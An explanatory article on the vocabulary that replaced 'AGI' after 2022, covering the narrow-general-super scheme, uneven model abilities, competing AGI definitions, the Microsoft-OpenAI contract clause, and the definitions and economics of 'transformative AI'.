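# Terms used in place of "AGI" since 2022

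## What did narrow, general and super mean, and what stopped fitting?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. For roughly two decades it was the middle category in a scheme that divided AI into narrow, general and super intelligence. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, many people who build, study and regulate AI have switched to other terms, chiefly "transformative AI", "powerful AI", "frontier AI", "general-purpose AI model" and "superintelligence". Companies had their own reasons for dropping "AGI", but the three-way scheme had also become harder to use for sorting systems.

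### The three words

A narrow AI system does one task or a few related tasks. In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, gives the examples of recognising zip codes, detecting credit card fraud and filtering spam. An AGI, on most accounts, can do the range of mental tasks that people can, about as well as they do. Superintelligence, in its older sense, is AI far more capable than people in most or all fields.

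The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about how new technology could set off an arms race. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in almost any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The criterion was whether a system could replace a person in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle, and it did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

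The phrase spread a few years later among researchers who disliked where their field was going. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces this to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. She says they convinced some researchers that their colleagues were training machines for single tasks and losing sight of broadly capable ones, and that "AGI" was meant to return the field to its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the word as a pejorative for everybody else's research. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever also described "general AI" as a reaction to a chess machine that could beat Kasparov but do nothing else.

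Accounts disagree about when the phrase "artificial general intelligence" was coined. Toner puts it in the early 2000s, while Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) puts it in the mid-20th century. Toner's date is too late, because Gubrud's paper had already used the phrase. The Science News date probably fits the goal of building such a system, which is much older than the phrase.

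The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name, in which he used it to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

### Two measures on one ladder

People have often treated narrow, general and super AI as successive stages. Jerome Glenn does so in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a submission to the United Nations, and argues that the initial conditions of AGI will determine whether superintelligence benefits humanity.

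The two steps on this ladder, however, measure different things. Moving from narrow to general increases breadth, or how many kinds of task a system can do. Moving from general to super increases level, or how well a system does a task, usually compared with people. A chess computer that no human can beat still counts as narrow because it has almost no breadth, despite its very high level.

This did no harm for a long time, because every working system was narrow and the terms only had to separate what existed from what did not. Many people also expected level and breadth to rise together. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Sutskever recalled the old belief that a machine able to play chess could do all sorts of other amazing things. Chess turned out to be a narrow task, so a machine could reach a high level at it without breadth. The scheme called such a machine narrow, but had no word for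 a system that was broad without reaching a high level.

The distinction between general intelligence and superintelligence was weak even in theory. Gubrud thought that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing it, because a machine does not tire, has direct access to databases and fast processors, and does not need twenty years of education before its owners can copy it. Gubrud also expected AI to evolve through varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If that is right, few systems would ever stay in the middle category. Some writers have merged the top two categories. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website of the US Marine Corps University, uses both "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in all relevant domains.

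### Breadth without an even level

Large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, were the missing case. Toner judges that the original ChatGPT was below human level in most ways yet clearly general, in a way that AI had not been before such models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was much stronger but still very uneven.

Such abilities are jagged, meaning they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. Science News describes models that answer PhD-level science questions accurately and then miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Its medical example is more telling because the unevenness is within a single profession. One study suggested that GPT-4 could outperform physicians at diagnosis, but more detailed research found that comparable models did far worse than doctors in tests that mimicked real conditions.

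Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988, holds that what is easy for humans is hard for machines and the reverse. The usual example is that a computer can do arithmetic but a robot can't fold laundry, which contrasts mental work with physical work. With language models, the same unevenness appears within mental work, and within a single system.

Sutskever found the term "AGI" confusing "because it emphasizes generality above all else", according to a reader's comment under *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 overview of the vocabulary. The comment also quotes Sutskever as regretting the choice to "double down on the term AGI". GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, was already general AI, but people at OpenAI did not feel comfortable calling it AGI because they wanted human-level competence too. The name refers only to breadth, but its users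 also meant a level of competence, without saying so. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a human being is not an AGI either, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning to make up for it.

None of the three terms fits GPT-4 well, because its abilities are broad but uneven. "Narrow" is wrong because GPT-4 can do many kinds of tasks. "General" fits that breadth but suggests human-level ability, which GPT-4 reaches only in some areas. "Super" describes only a few of its abilities.

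"Levels of AGI", a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single ladder with two separate measures. It rates breadth from narrow to general, and performance in six grades: no AI, emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. The paper rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", which means that across many kinds of mental task it performs about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. The scheme has a place for broad, middling systems. But as Scientific American points out, the paper does not specify which tasks to test, how many of them separate a narrow system from a general one, or how to set the human benchmark. A single grade for a whole system also hides the jaggedness of its abilities, since two systems with the same grade could fail at entirely different things.

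### A cloud of definitions

Almost every definition of AGI takes some position on breadth and level, and the positions differ. Toner's essay collects several, including these:

- OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"
- Google DeepMind: "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks"
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can"
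- François Chollet, who designed a well-known reasoning test for AI: "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data"

A jagged system with one stubborn weakness could meet Google DeepMind's definition, which says "most", and fail the one from the company's chief executive, which says "all". OpenAI's charter sets the bar at better-than-human work, while Google DeepMind's definition requires only equal work. The charter also counts only work that somebody would pay for. Chollet's definition concerns how fast a system learns, so a system with many skills might still do badly on it. Microsoft and OpenAI also share a financial definition, according to a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the AI evaluation group METR cites.

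The word has also come to cover fewer tasks. Science News describes an early sense that covered every human task, including making coffee and fixing a car. As robotics lagged, most of the field limited the word to tasks a person could do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable computer tasks.

Toner argues that "AGI" has always been a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. Toner does not consider fuzziness a fault in itself, since people manage with other fuzzy concepts, such as love and justice. When every real system was narrow, listeners could still take "AGI" to mean something much more capable and general, and it hardly mattered which definition they had in mind. It also seemed possible that the differences would never matter. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, it might have met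 all the definitions at about the same time.

Because AI progress has been uneven across abilities, a system may now meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Toner argues that today's best systems are past some people's definitions and well short of others'. She cites serious people who declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. One speaker may mean a 2025 chatbot with access to tools and another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and they may not notice the mismatch. Toner recommends that people name the specific milestone they mean.

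The early definitions of AGI already differed widely, though they look more uniform in hindsight. Gubrud's AGI needed no consciousness, while Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, whose definition Toner also lists, wanted a program with its own thoughts, worries and feelings. One reader replied to Toner that the definitions were fairly standard a decade ago, and that people with something to gain have since bent them. The shrinking that Science News describes lends some support to the claim about bending, though robotics explains at least part of the shrinking.

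### Four test systems

Some of the newer terms concern how developers build a system, so two technical notions come first. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many uses. Stanford researchers introduced the term in 2021. GPT-4 is a typical example. OpenAI trained it once, at great expense, and other companies then built tutoring, coding and customer-service products on it.

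Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for decimals. (The similar-looking FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip.) For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Compute measures the effort that goes into a model. It is neither breadth nor level,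 although in language models both have tended to rise with it.

Four systems, three real and one imagined, cover most of the cases that a term has to handle.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence and does little else. In a blind competition in 2020, many of its predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory measurements, a level of accuracy no person could reach unaided. Morris and colleagues list AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI. The research group Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

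GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, writes, translates, programs and answers questions on almost any subject. OpenAI reported that it scored in around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam. Mitchell warns that such scores mean less for a machine than for a person, because a machine that passes may not be able to do other things that a person with the same score could. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it used to train GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 7,000 times the figure for AlphaFold 2.

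GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, does the same kinds of work at a much higher level and can also act as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself. It is the current example of a system that is very broad but still jagged. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it used to train the model. The total is probably higher than GPT-4's, but that is a guess.

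The fourth system is imaginary, so its training compute is unknown. It can do any job that people do at a computer at least as well as a competent professional, but it has no body, so it cannot cook, nurse or lay bricks.

### The terms that took over

Only some of the terms used in place of "AGI" are new. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* dates several of them to well before ChatGPT's release.

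| Term | Early use | New or revived after 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Bostrom's book, 2014; the word itself is older | Revived: OpenAI took it up in 2023 |
| Transformative AI | Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Older term, still in use |
| General-purpose AI model | EU drafts had "general purpose AI system" before ChatGPT; "model" came in with the final AI Act, 2024 | New wording of an older phrase |
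| Frontier AI | Policy papers and an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | New |
| Powerful AI | An essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 2024; a loose description before that | New as a set term |

Toner jokes that in 2022 the field could have dropped "AGI" and coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is "obviously" a totally different thing. The phrase had already appeared in slightly earlier EU drafts, but the two terms do resemble each other. According to the 2023 overview, "general-purpose AI" sets a lower bar, covering GPT-4 as well as a hypothetical AGI. "Frontier AI" departs further from the old scheme because the overview defines it relative to the best systems of the time. GPT-4 counted as frontier AI in 2023 but would stop counting once much more powerful models came out. Under a fixed definition, a system that has met the standard cannot later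 fall short merely because a rival improves.

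## Why did AI companies and researchers turn away from "AGI"?

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". By August he was calling AGI "not a super useful term". Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, used the contrast to show how quickly the industry's mood had changed. Executives at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce also distanced themselves from the word, usually complaining that it was vague or overhyped. Journalists and critics have suggested other motives. The public had come to associate AGI with catastrophe, and its arrival would have contractual consequences worth billions of dollars for OpenAI and Microsoft.

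### Vagueness and disappointment

Altman had been complaining about the word for some time. In a Bloomberg interview that same January, quoted by PYMNTS (2025), he said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". He added that each of OpenAI's five levels of AI progress was one that some people would call AGI. In June he told a business conference that even one person will often define the word in different ways (AI Magazine, 2025). He made the August remark when CNBC asked whether OpenAI's new GPT-5 model brought AGI any closer (Newsio, 2025).

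Hayden Field collected similar statements from other companies in The Verge's *It's the great AGI rebrand* (December 2025). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, avoids conversations about AGI because people's definitions differ so much that "the difficulty of the problem varies by factors of a trillion". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AGI had always seemed to be "a marketing term". A year later Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called it "outdated", according to Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing*.

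Calling the term "outdated" rather than "vague" implies that it used to work. That fits Toner's argument that the competing definitions did little harm while every real system fell far short of all of them. OpenAI's own view had changed similarly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* notes that in March 2025 the company wrote that it had once expected AGI to be a sudden break, but now expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, with no special break at the first one to count as AGI. If progress is that gradual, the date of AGI's arrival depends largely on where people set the threshold.

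The term "AGI" is vague, but that can't fully explain why companies and researchers turned away from it when they did. People disagreed about the definition long before 2025, and companies still used the term enthusiastically. OpenAI's head of sales, for example, called her team "AGI Sherpas".

Goldman attributes much of the change to disappointment. Microsoft researchers had claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and many people expected GPT-5 to be a breakthrough, but they saw incremental improvements when it came out in August 2025. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, said that GPT-5 was nowhere near AGI. Gizmodo argued that companies were dropping the goal because large language models cannot reach it.

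Disappointment probably sped up the move away from "AGI" but did not start it. Altman had called the term "sloppy" and Amodei had called it a "marketing term" months before GPT-5. Gizmodo's explanation is also less convincing now, because models have improved a great deal since it appeared. Even at the time, some people were giving up on the question because they thought AGI had already arrived.

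### A frightening word

In the 2024 essay that established the term "powerful AI", Dario Amodei objected to the science-fiction baggage and imprecision of "AGI". Few other executives have said this so directly, and most of the evidence that fear played a part in the move away from "AGI" is circumstantial.

Field argues that AI companies spent years describing how their technology might destroy everything, and that this was good publicity for a while because investors were drawn to anything that powerful. Then the public soured on the idea, with hunger strikes and a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Companies that wanted to sell AI to ordinary customers had reason to look for a less loaded name.

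By the end of 2025, Meta was using "personal superintelligence" in place of "AGI", Microsoft "humanist superintelligence", Amazon "useful general intelligence" and Anthropic "powerful AI". Some of the changes were abrupt. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was still talking about building general intelligence in January 2025 but had switched to "personal superintelligence" by July. Microsoft presented "humanist superintelligence" on a website with soft colours, pictures of nature and the heading "Approachable Intelligence".

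Most of these labels sound reassuring, which supports Field's explanation. But two of the four use the noun "superintelligence", which in its older sense is a more alarming prospect than AGI, and Anthropic made no effort to sound modest either. Public unease therefore explains the adjectives "personal" and "humanist" better than it explains why anyone dropped "AGI".

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

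The term "AGI" also had legal force for OpenAI and Microsoft. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a 2018 document that warned prospective OpenAI investors that nobody could easily predict what money would be for in a "post-AGI world". The document advised them to think of an investment as something like a donation.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved AGI. This limit was meant to keep AGI itself out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. Only OpenAI could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025).

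Outsiders did not know how the contract defined AGI until 2026, when the contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The 36-page document, described in The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, repeats the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word. Like the charter, it does not specify which work counts, how much of it makes up "most", or which humans the system has to beat.

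A later agreement, from 2023, added a profit threshold. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's December 2024 account, in which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once its systems could earn enough to pay Microsoft and the other early investors the full profits they were owed, about $100 billion in all. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* interprets this threshold as an addition to the requirement that AGI outperform humans. The threshold was also far off, since OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

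The profit test makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a definition of intelligence. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to planning documents from that time described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That target is close to the test's $100 billion threshold, which suggests that the test worked roughly as a promise that Microsoft would collect its money before it lost its rights.

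Profit is a flawed measure of AI because it depends on the market as well as on what the system can do. If only one company had the imagined system that can do any job done at a computer, it could easily make $100 billion. With the same system, the company might never make that much if five rivals sold equally good ones and competition pushed prices down to cost.

The contract gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposing interests in when AGI was declared. An early declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would make one prematurely. Goldman writes that Microsoft was pushing to remove the AGI clause in 2025 and had considered walking away from the deal. Goldman also cites a Wired report about an argument inside OpenAI over whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, which some feared could complicate a later declaration of AGI.

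Some of the executives' remarks about the term therefore seem to reflect commercial interests. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". At the time, Microsoft's largest AI partner had the right to claim such a milestone, and Microsoft stood to lose if it did. Nadella later told investors that AGI as the contract defined it would not arrive anytime soon. He may well have believed both statements, but they also suited Microsoft.

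OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI came first, and it could now pursue AGI on its own. According to OpenAI's announcement, limits based on computing power would apply if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to pursue AGI before a declaration. Unlike AGI, computing power is something engineers can measure.

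The Decoder complained that the companies had not revealed who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found the definition unclear. The companies did have a definition. Their joint statement in February 2026 said that the "contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether it had arrived remained the same. But neither announcement included the definition, so it is unclear whether the $100 billion test survived the October agreement.

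Two months after that statement, on April 27, 2026, the companies changed the terms again. The table compares OpenAI's October and April announcements.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
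| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The April announcement does not mention AGI. It describes the payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead. The Decoder and The Verge came to the same conclusion. The new terms let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, including Amazon. Alex Heath argued in Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* that the extra computing power was worth more to OpenAI than the right to declare AGI. He also thought the expert panel had been "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

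The contract is good evidence that a vague term can be expensive. The two companies had strong incentives to define AGI precisely, and they tried a sentence from a charter, a profit figure and a panel of experts before replacing the term with dates and a cap on payments. The contract explains less about the industry as a whole, because Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were not parties to it, and Dario Amodei already disliked the term in 2024.

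### The charge that it is all marketing

Some critics think "AGI" and its replacements are all sales talk. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the promise of AGI as central to AI companies' pitch to investors. An article it cites reports that Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by Ilya Sutskever, was worth $30 billion within about a year of his leaving OpenAI. The startup's name doesn't include "AGI", so companies can apparently attract investors without the term. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, has described talk of AGI as marketing "hypnosis".

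Field says the new labels still mean "essentially, the same thing". That is a fair description of how companies use them, but the companies' stated definitions are not quite the same. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires a "highly autonomous" system, while Microsoft says its humanist superintelligence is not meant to be an unbounded entity with a high degree of autonomy. A system could therefore fit one description but not the other. It is unclear whether Microsoft will build something different as a result.

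Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Goldman that Altman's dismissal of the term "AGI" was a way to avoid regulation while OpenAI kept building more powerful models. He compared it to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is a drug, and said it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI only in private with their investors.

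There is no direct evidence of that motive, and avoiding the term "AGI" would have little legal effect in Europe, where the EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" whatever companies call them. The accusation is more plausible as a point about public debate, because opposition to a goal is harder to organise when the companies pursuing it keep changing its name. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, did not speculate about motives, but he considers it dangerous that some companies are explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, whatever name they use for that goal.

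Others welcomed the change whatever the reason for it. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, called it "very healthy" because markets reward results rather than vague stories about the future. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist at a digital health company, said that the term had never been useful and that its promoters draw resources away from more practical applications. Both have commercial interests, but the basic argument doesn't depend on those interests. People should replace a word that is too vague to use, even if the company proposing the replacement has bad motives.

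That argument only works if the replacement term is clearer. Meta describes what "personal superintelligence" will do for its users, including helping them to be better friends, but gives no test that would show when it had been built. That makes the term less clear than "AGI" in OpenAI's charter, which at least defines it by comparison with human work.

### Who still says "AGI"

The retreat from "AGI" was only partial. OpenAI kept the term in its mission when it reorganised in October 2025, and OpenAI's *Our structure* still gives that mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". That sentence was central to the 2026 trial, in which Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. According to The Information, the judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The court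 could consider whether OpenAI had broken its promise about AGI without a long argument over what AGI is.

Musk also still uses the term "AGI". In a March 2026 post, which *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists among the trial exhibits, he predicted that Tesla would build AGI and would probably be the first to build a humanoid version. According to Windows Central, Altman has suggested that AGI may already have gone by, which seems inconsistent with calling the term useless.

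Some people outside the AI companies have become more willing to use the term "AGI". The investment firm Sequoia Capital declared that "AGI is here, now" and gave coding agents as the first example. It admitted that it had no precise definition, and it has an interest in the claim because it invests in AI. The novelist Sloan (2026) took the same view that January in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, arguing that AI had achieved generality and people could move on to new questions. Both uses are closer to the literal meaning of "general" than to the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system that outperforms people at most paid work.

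People at Google differ in how willing they are to discuss AGI. Dean avoids the subject, but Toner's 2026 essay quotes definitions of AGI from Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. In August 2025 Goldman found that executives at Google DeepMind and Anthropic still called themselves "AGI-pilled". Some people use that phrase for the belief that AGI is imminent, and others only for the belief that models will keep getting better.

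## What does "transformative AI" measure?

"Transformative AI" is the best-known term that defines advanced AI by its effect on the world, which is one way to avoid the arguments over AGI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review of 101 definitions, groups it with other terms for AI's impact on society. The review has separate categories for terms that describe a system's form, the route to building it and its dangerous capabilities. "Transformative AI" began in philanthropy, where a funder used it to help decide which kinds of future AI to worry about, and economists have since adopted it.

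### A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

Holden Karnofsky gave the standard definition of transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined it, roughly, as AI that "precipitates a transition" on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, and Karnofsky wanted to know how large the effects could be.

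Karnofsky admitted that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition. AI meets it if at least one of these descriptions fits:

- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
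- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that AI meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too.

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be looser than "AGI" or "superintelligence". A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it lacked many other human abilities. He included such cases because their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence, and because his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years relied on there being many routes to it.

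Many readers took the definition to mean a much smaller change than intended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, partly blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. In his plots of six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, the change that followed the original Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, both world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. On this reading, AI that mattered as much as electricity would fall well short of being transformative.

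The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is still ambiguous. By one estimate, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020. If the measure is the amount of growth, ordinary computers have arguably already helped bring about a large enough transition. The best answer is that the Industrial Revolution stands out for how much it changed the rate of growth, and a later version of the definition relies on that change.

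### Ten times faster growth

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the idea in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). World economic growth rose tenfold, from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. By analogy, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now if people used it wherever that was profitable.

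An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

At 3% annual growth, close to the present rate, output doubles in about 23 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0296). At 30%, it doubles in about 2.6 years (0.693 ÷ 0.262).

| Annual growth | Where the figure comes from | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | World economy before 1700 | 693 years | 1.01 |
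| 1% | World economy after 1850 | 70 years | 1.10 |
| 3% | Roughly the present rate | 23 years | 1.34 |
| 6% | More than most economists thought plausible this century, according to Cotra | 12 years | 1.79 |
| 30% | Ten times the present rate | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

The economy now takes about 23 years to double. If it grew 30% a year, it would become about 470 times larger in that time. Cotra called this growth rate a very extreme standard.

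People disagree about whether any technology could raise growth to 30% a year. In an interview with Daniel Filan, published as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described a survey in which economists' forecasts of growth up to 2100 centred on about 2% a year. Her colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to several thousand years of history and found that a growth rate that keeps rising fits the long record well, but not the last hundred years. Economists who look at the past century will find 30% absurd. Growth has sped up enormously over the past ten thousand years, but only a few times, which is thin evidence for another acceleration.

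Cotra's proviso about profitable use means the definition concerns a system's potential effect, which is how fast the economy would grow if businesses everywhere adopted the software, even if they don't. Cotra also described a model that would double the economy within a couple of years "if you dropped it into the world today". The date matters because even a very capable model would add less if earlier AI had already sped up the economy.

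To forecast when such software might arrive, Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a single transformative model, with copies at work throughout the economy, because compute is easier to measure than growth. She started from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. One of her lower figures, 10²⁴ FLOP, is what a brain would perform over about 30 years of growing up. Figures based on how neural networks learn ran from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. The full range covered about 22 powers of ten, and the median date was around 2050. GPT-4's training compute probably exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, yet the model has not transformed the economy. That fits Cotra's own doubts about the figure, to which she had given little weight, and it shows why compute can only be a proxy for economic effect.

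### Narrow systems can qualify

The definition doesn't require a system to have broad abilities or to match people. Cotra told Filan that a transformative model could be superhuman at some things and have gaps in others, and that it might be somewhat less capable than a human overall. Someone who uses the term this way only has to decide whether the system's strengths are enough to change the economy, not whether it is general.

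Transformative AI need not be one broad system. Cotra's definition covers "a computer program or collection of computer programs", and Eric Drexler had already described one possible collection in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler pictured AI developing as a large set of services, each of which does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stops. Some services would help develop new ones, so the set could keep expanding to further tasks. Eventually it might cover everything people can do, including AI research, without any single system that had general abilities or pursued its own goals from one task to the next. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

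Suppose one system settles insurance claims, another drives lorries, another drafts contracts, and several thousand more each do one other job. All of them are narrow AI in the three-way scheme, but they would be transformative AI if together they made the economy grow by 30% a year.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts unrelated to Filan's interview of the same title, defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. It explicitly counted both broadly capable systems and sets of narrow ones. This threshold measures how much work AI takes over, not how fast the economy grows as a result.

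The reverse case is a very capable system that its owners keep locked in a laboratory. It doesn't meet Karnofsky's rough definition, because it brings about no transition. It could meet his detailed definition, since two of the descriptions there concern only what AI is capable of, and it could also meet Cotra's.

### Degrees of transformation

By the end of the 2010s, consultants and governments were already saying that AI was "transforming" business and daily life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to clarify the term "transformative AI" in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, noting that even specialists disagreed about what it meant. Michael Horowitz had earlier defined it as AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which excludes the systems that Karnofsky most wanted to include.

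Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared historians' examples of transformative technology and settled on "practically irreversible change" as their common feature. A change is practically irreversible if no group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity qualifies, since removing it now would probably kill a catastrophic number of people. They then sorted changes into three levels by how many parts of life they affect and how extreme they are.

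| Level | Kind of irreversible change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly in one domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | In most important aspects of life, usually with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Extreme enough to alter the main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

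"Narrowly" here describes the AI's effects and is unrelated to the term "narrow AI". A system with very broad capabilities would be narrowly transformative if it changed only warfare.

The levels are useful because they cover large changes that fall short of an industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of existing surveillance technology might be enough to produce the lowest level, and that progress in language models might produce the middle one. But their labels also add to the confusion, because Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their *radically* transformative AI. AI on a par with electricity would be transformative by their definition but not by his.

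They also point out that no single technology has clearly caused a change at the top level. The Industrial Revolution seems to have come from a cluster of inventions and social conditions, and historians disagree about how much of it to credit to the steam engine. If AI arrives alongside cheaper energy and better robots, people may never agree on whether AI "precipitated" the transition.

### Effects come late and depend on policy

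Statisticians can measure growth only after it has happened. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists this as a drawback of every term based on social impact, because people may recognize AI as transformative only after it has spread through the economy. The review therefore describes such terms as well suited to research on AI's effects but less suited to regulation. A law that covered only AI proven to be transformative would not apply until the transformation had already happened.

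Muehlhauser's account makes the timing even harder to determine. He saw a decent chance that developments within a few decades would more or less "lock in" the impact, but did not necessarily expect the full impact in that time. He suggests that by 1810 the effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed, though most were still to come. Someone judging the steam engine by the growth figures of 1810 would have greatly underestimated it.

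Defenders of the term can reply that it concerns what AI could do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define their levels by potential because nobody can be sure in advance how a technology will turn out. Cotra's proviso serves the same purpose. Somebody could also test a system for several of the abilities in Karnofsky's detailed definition before it went on sale.

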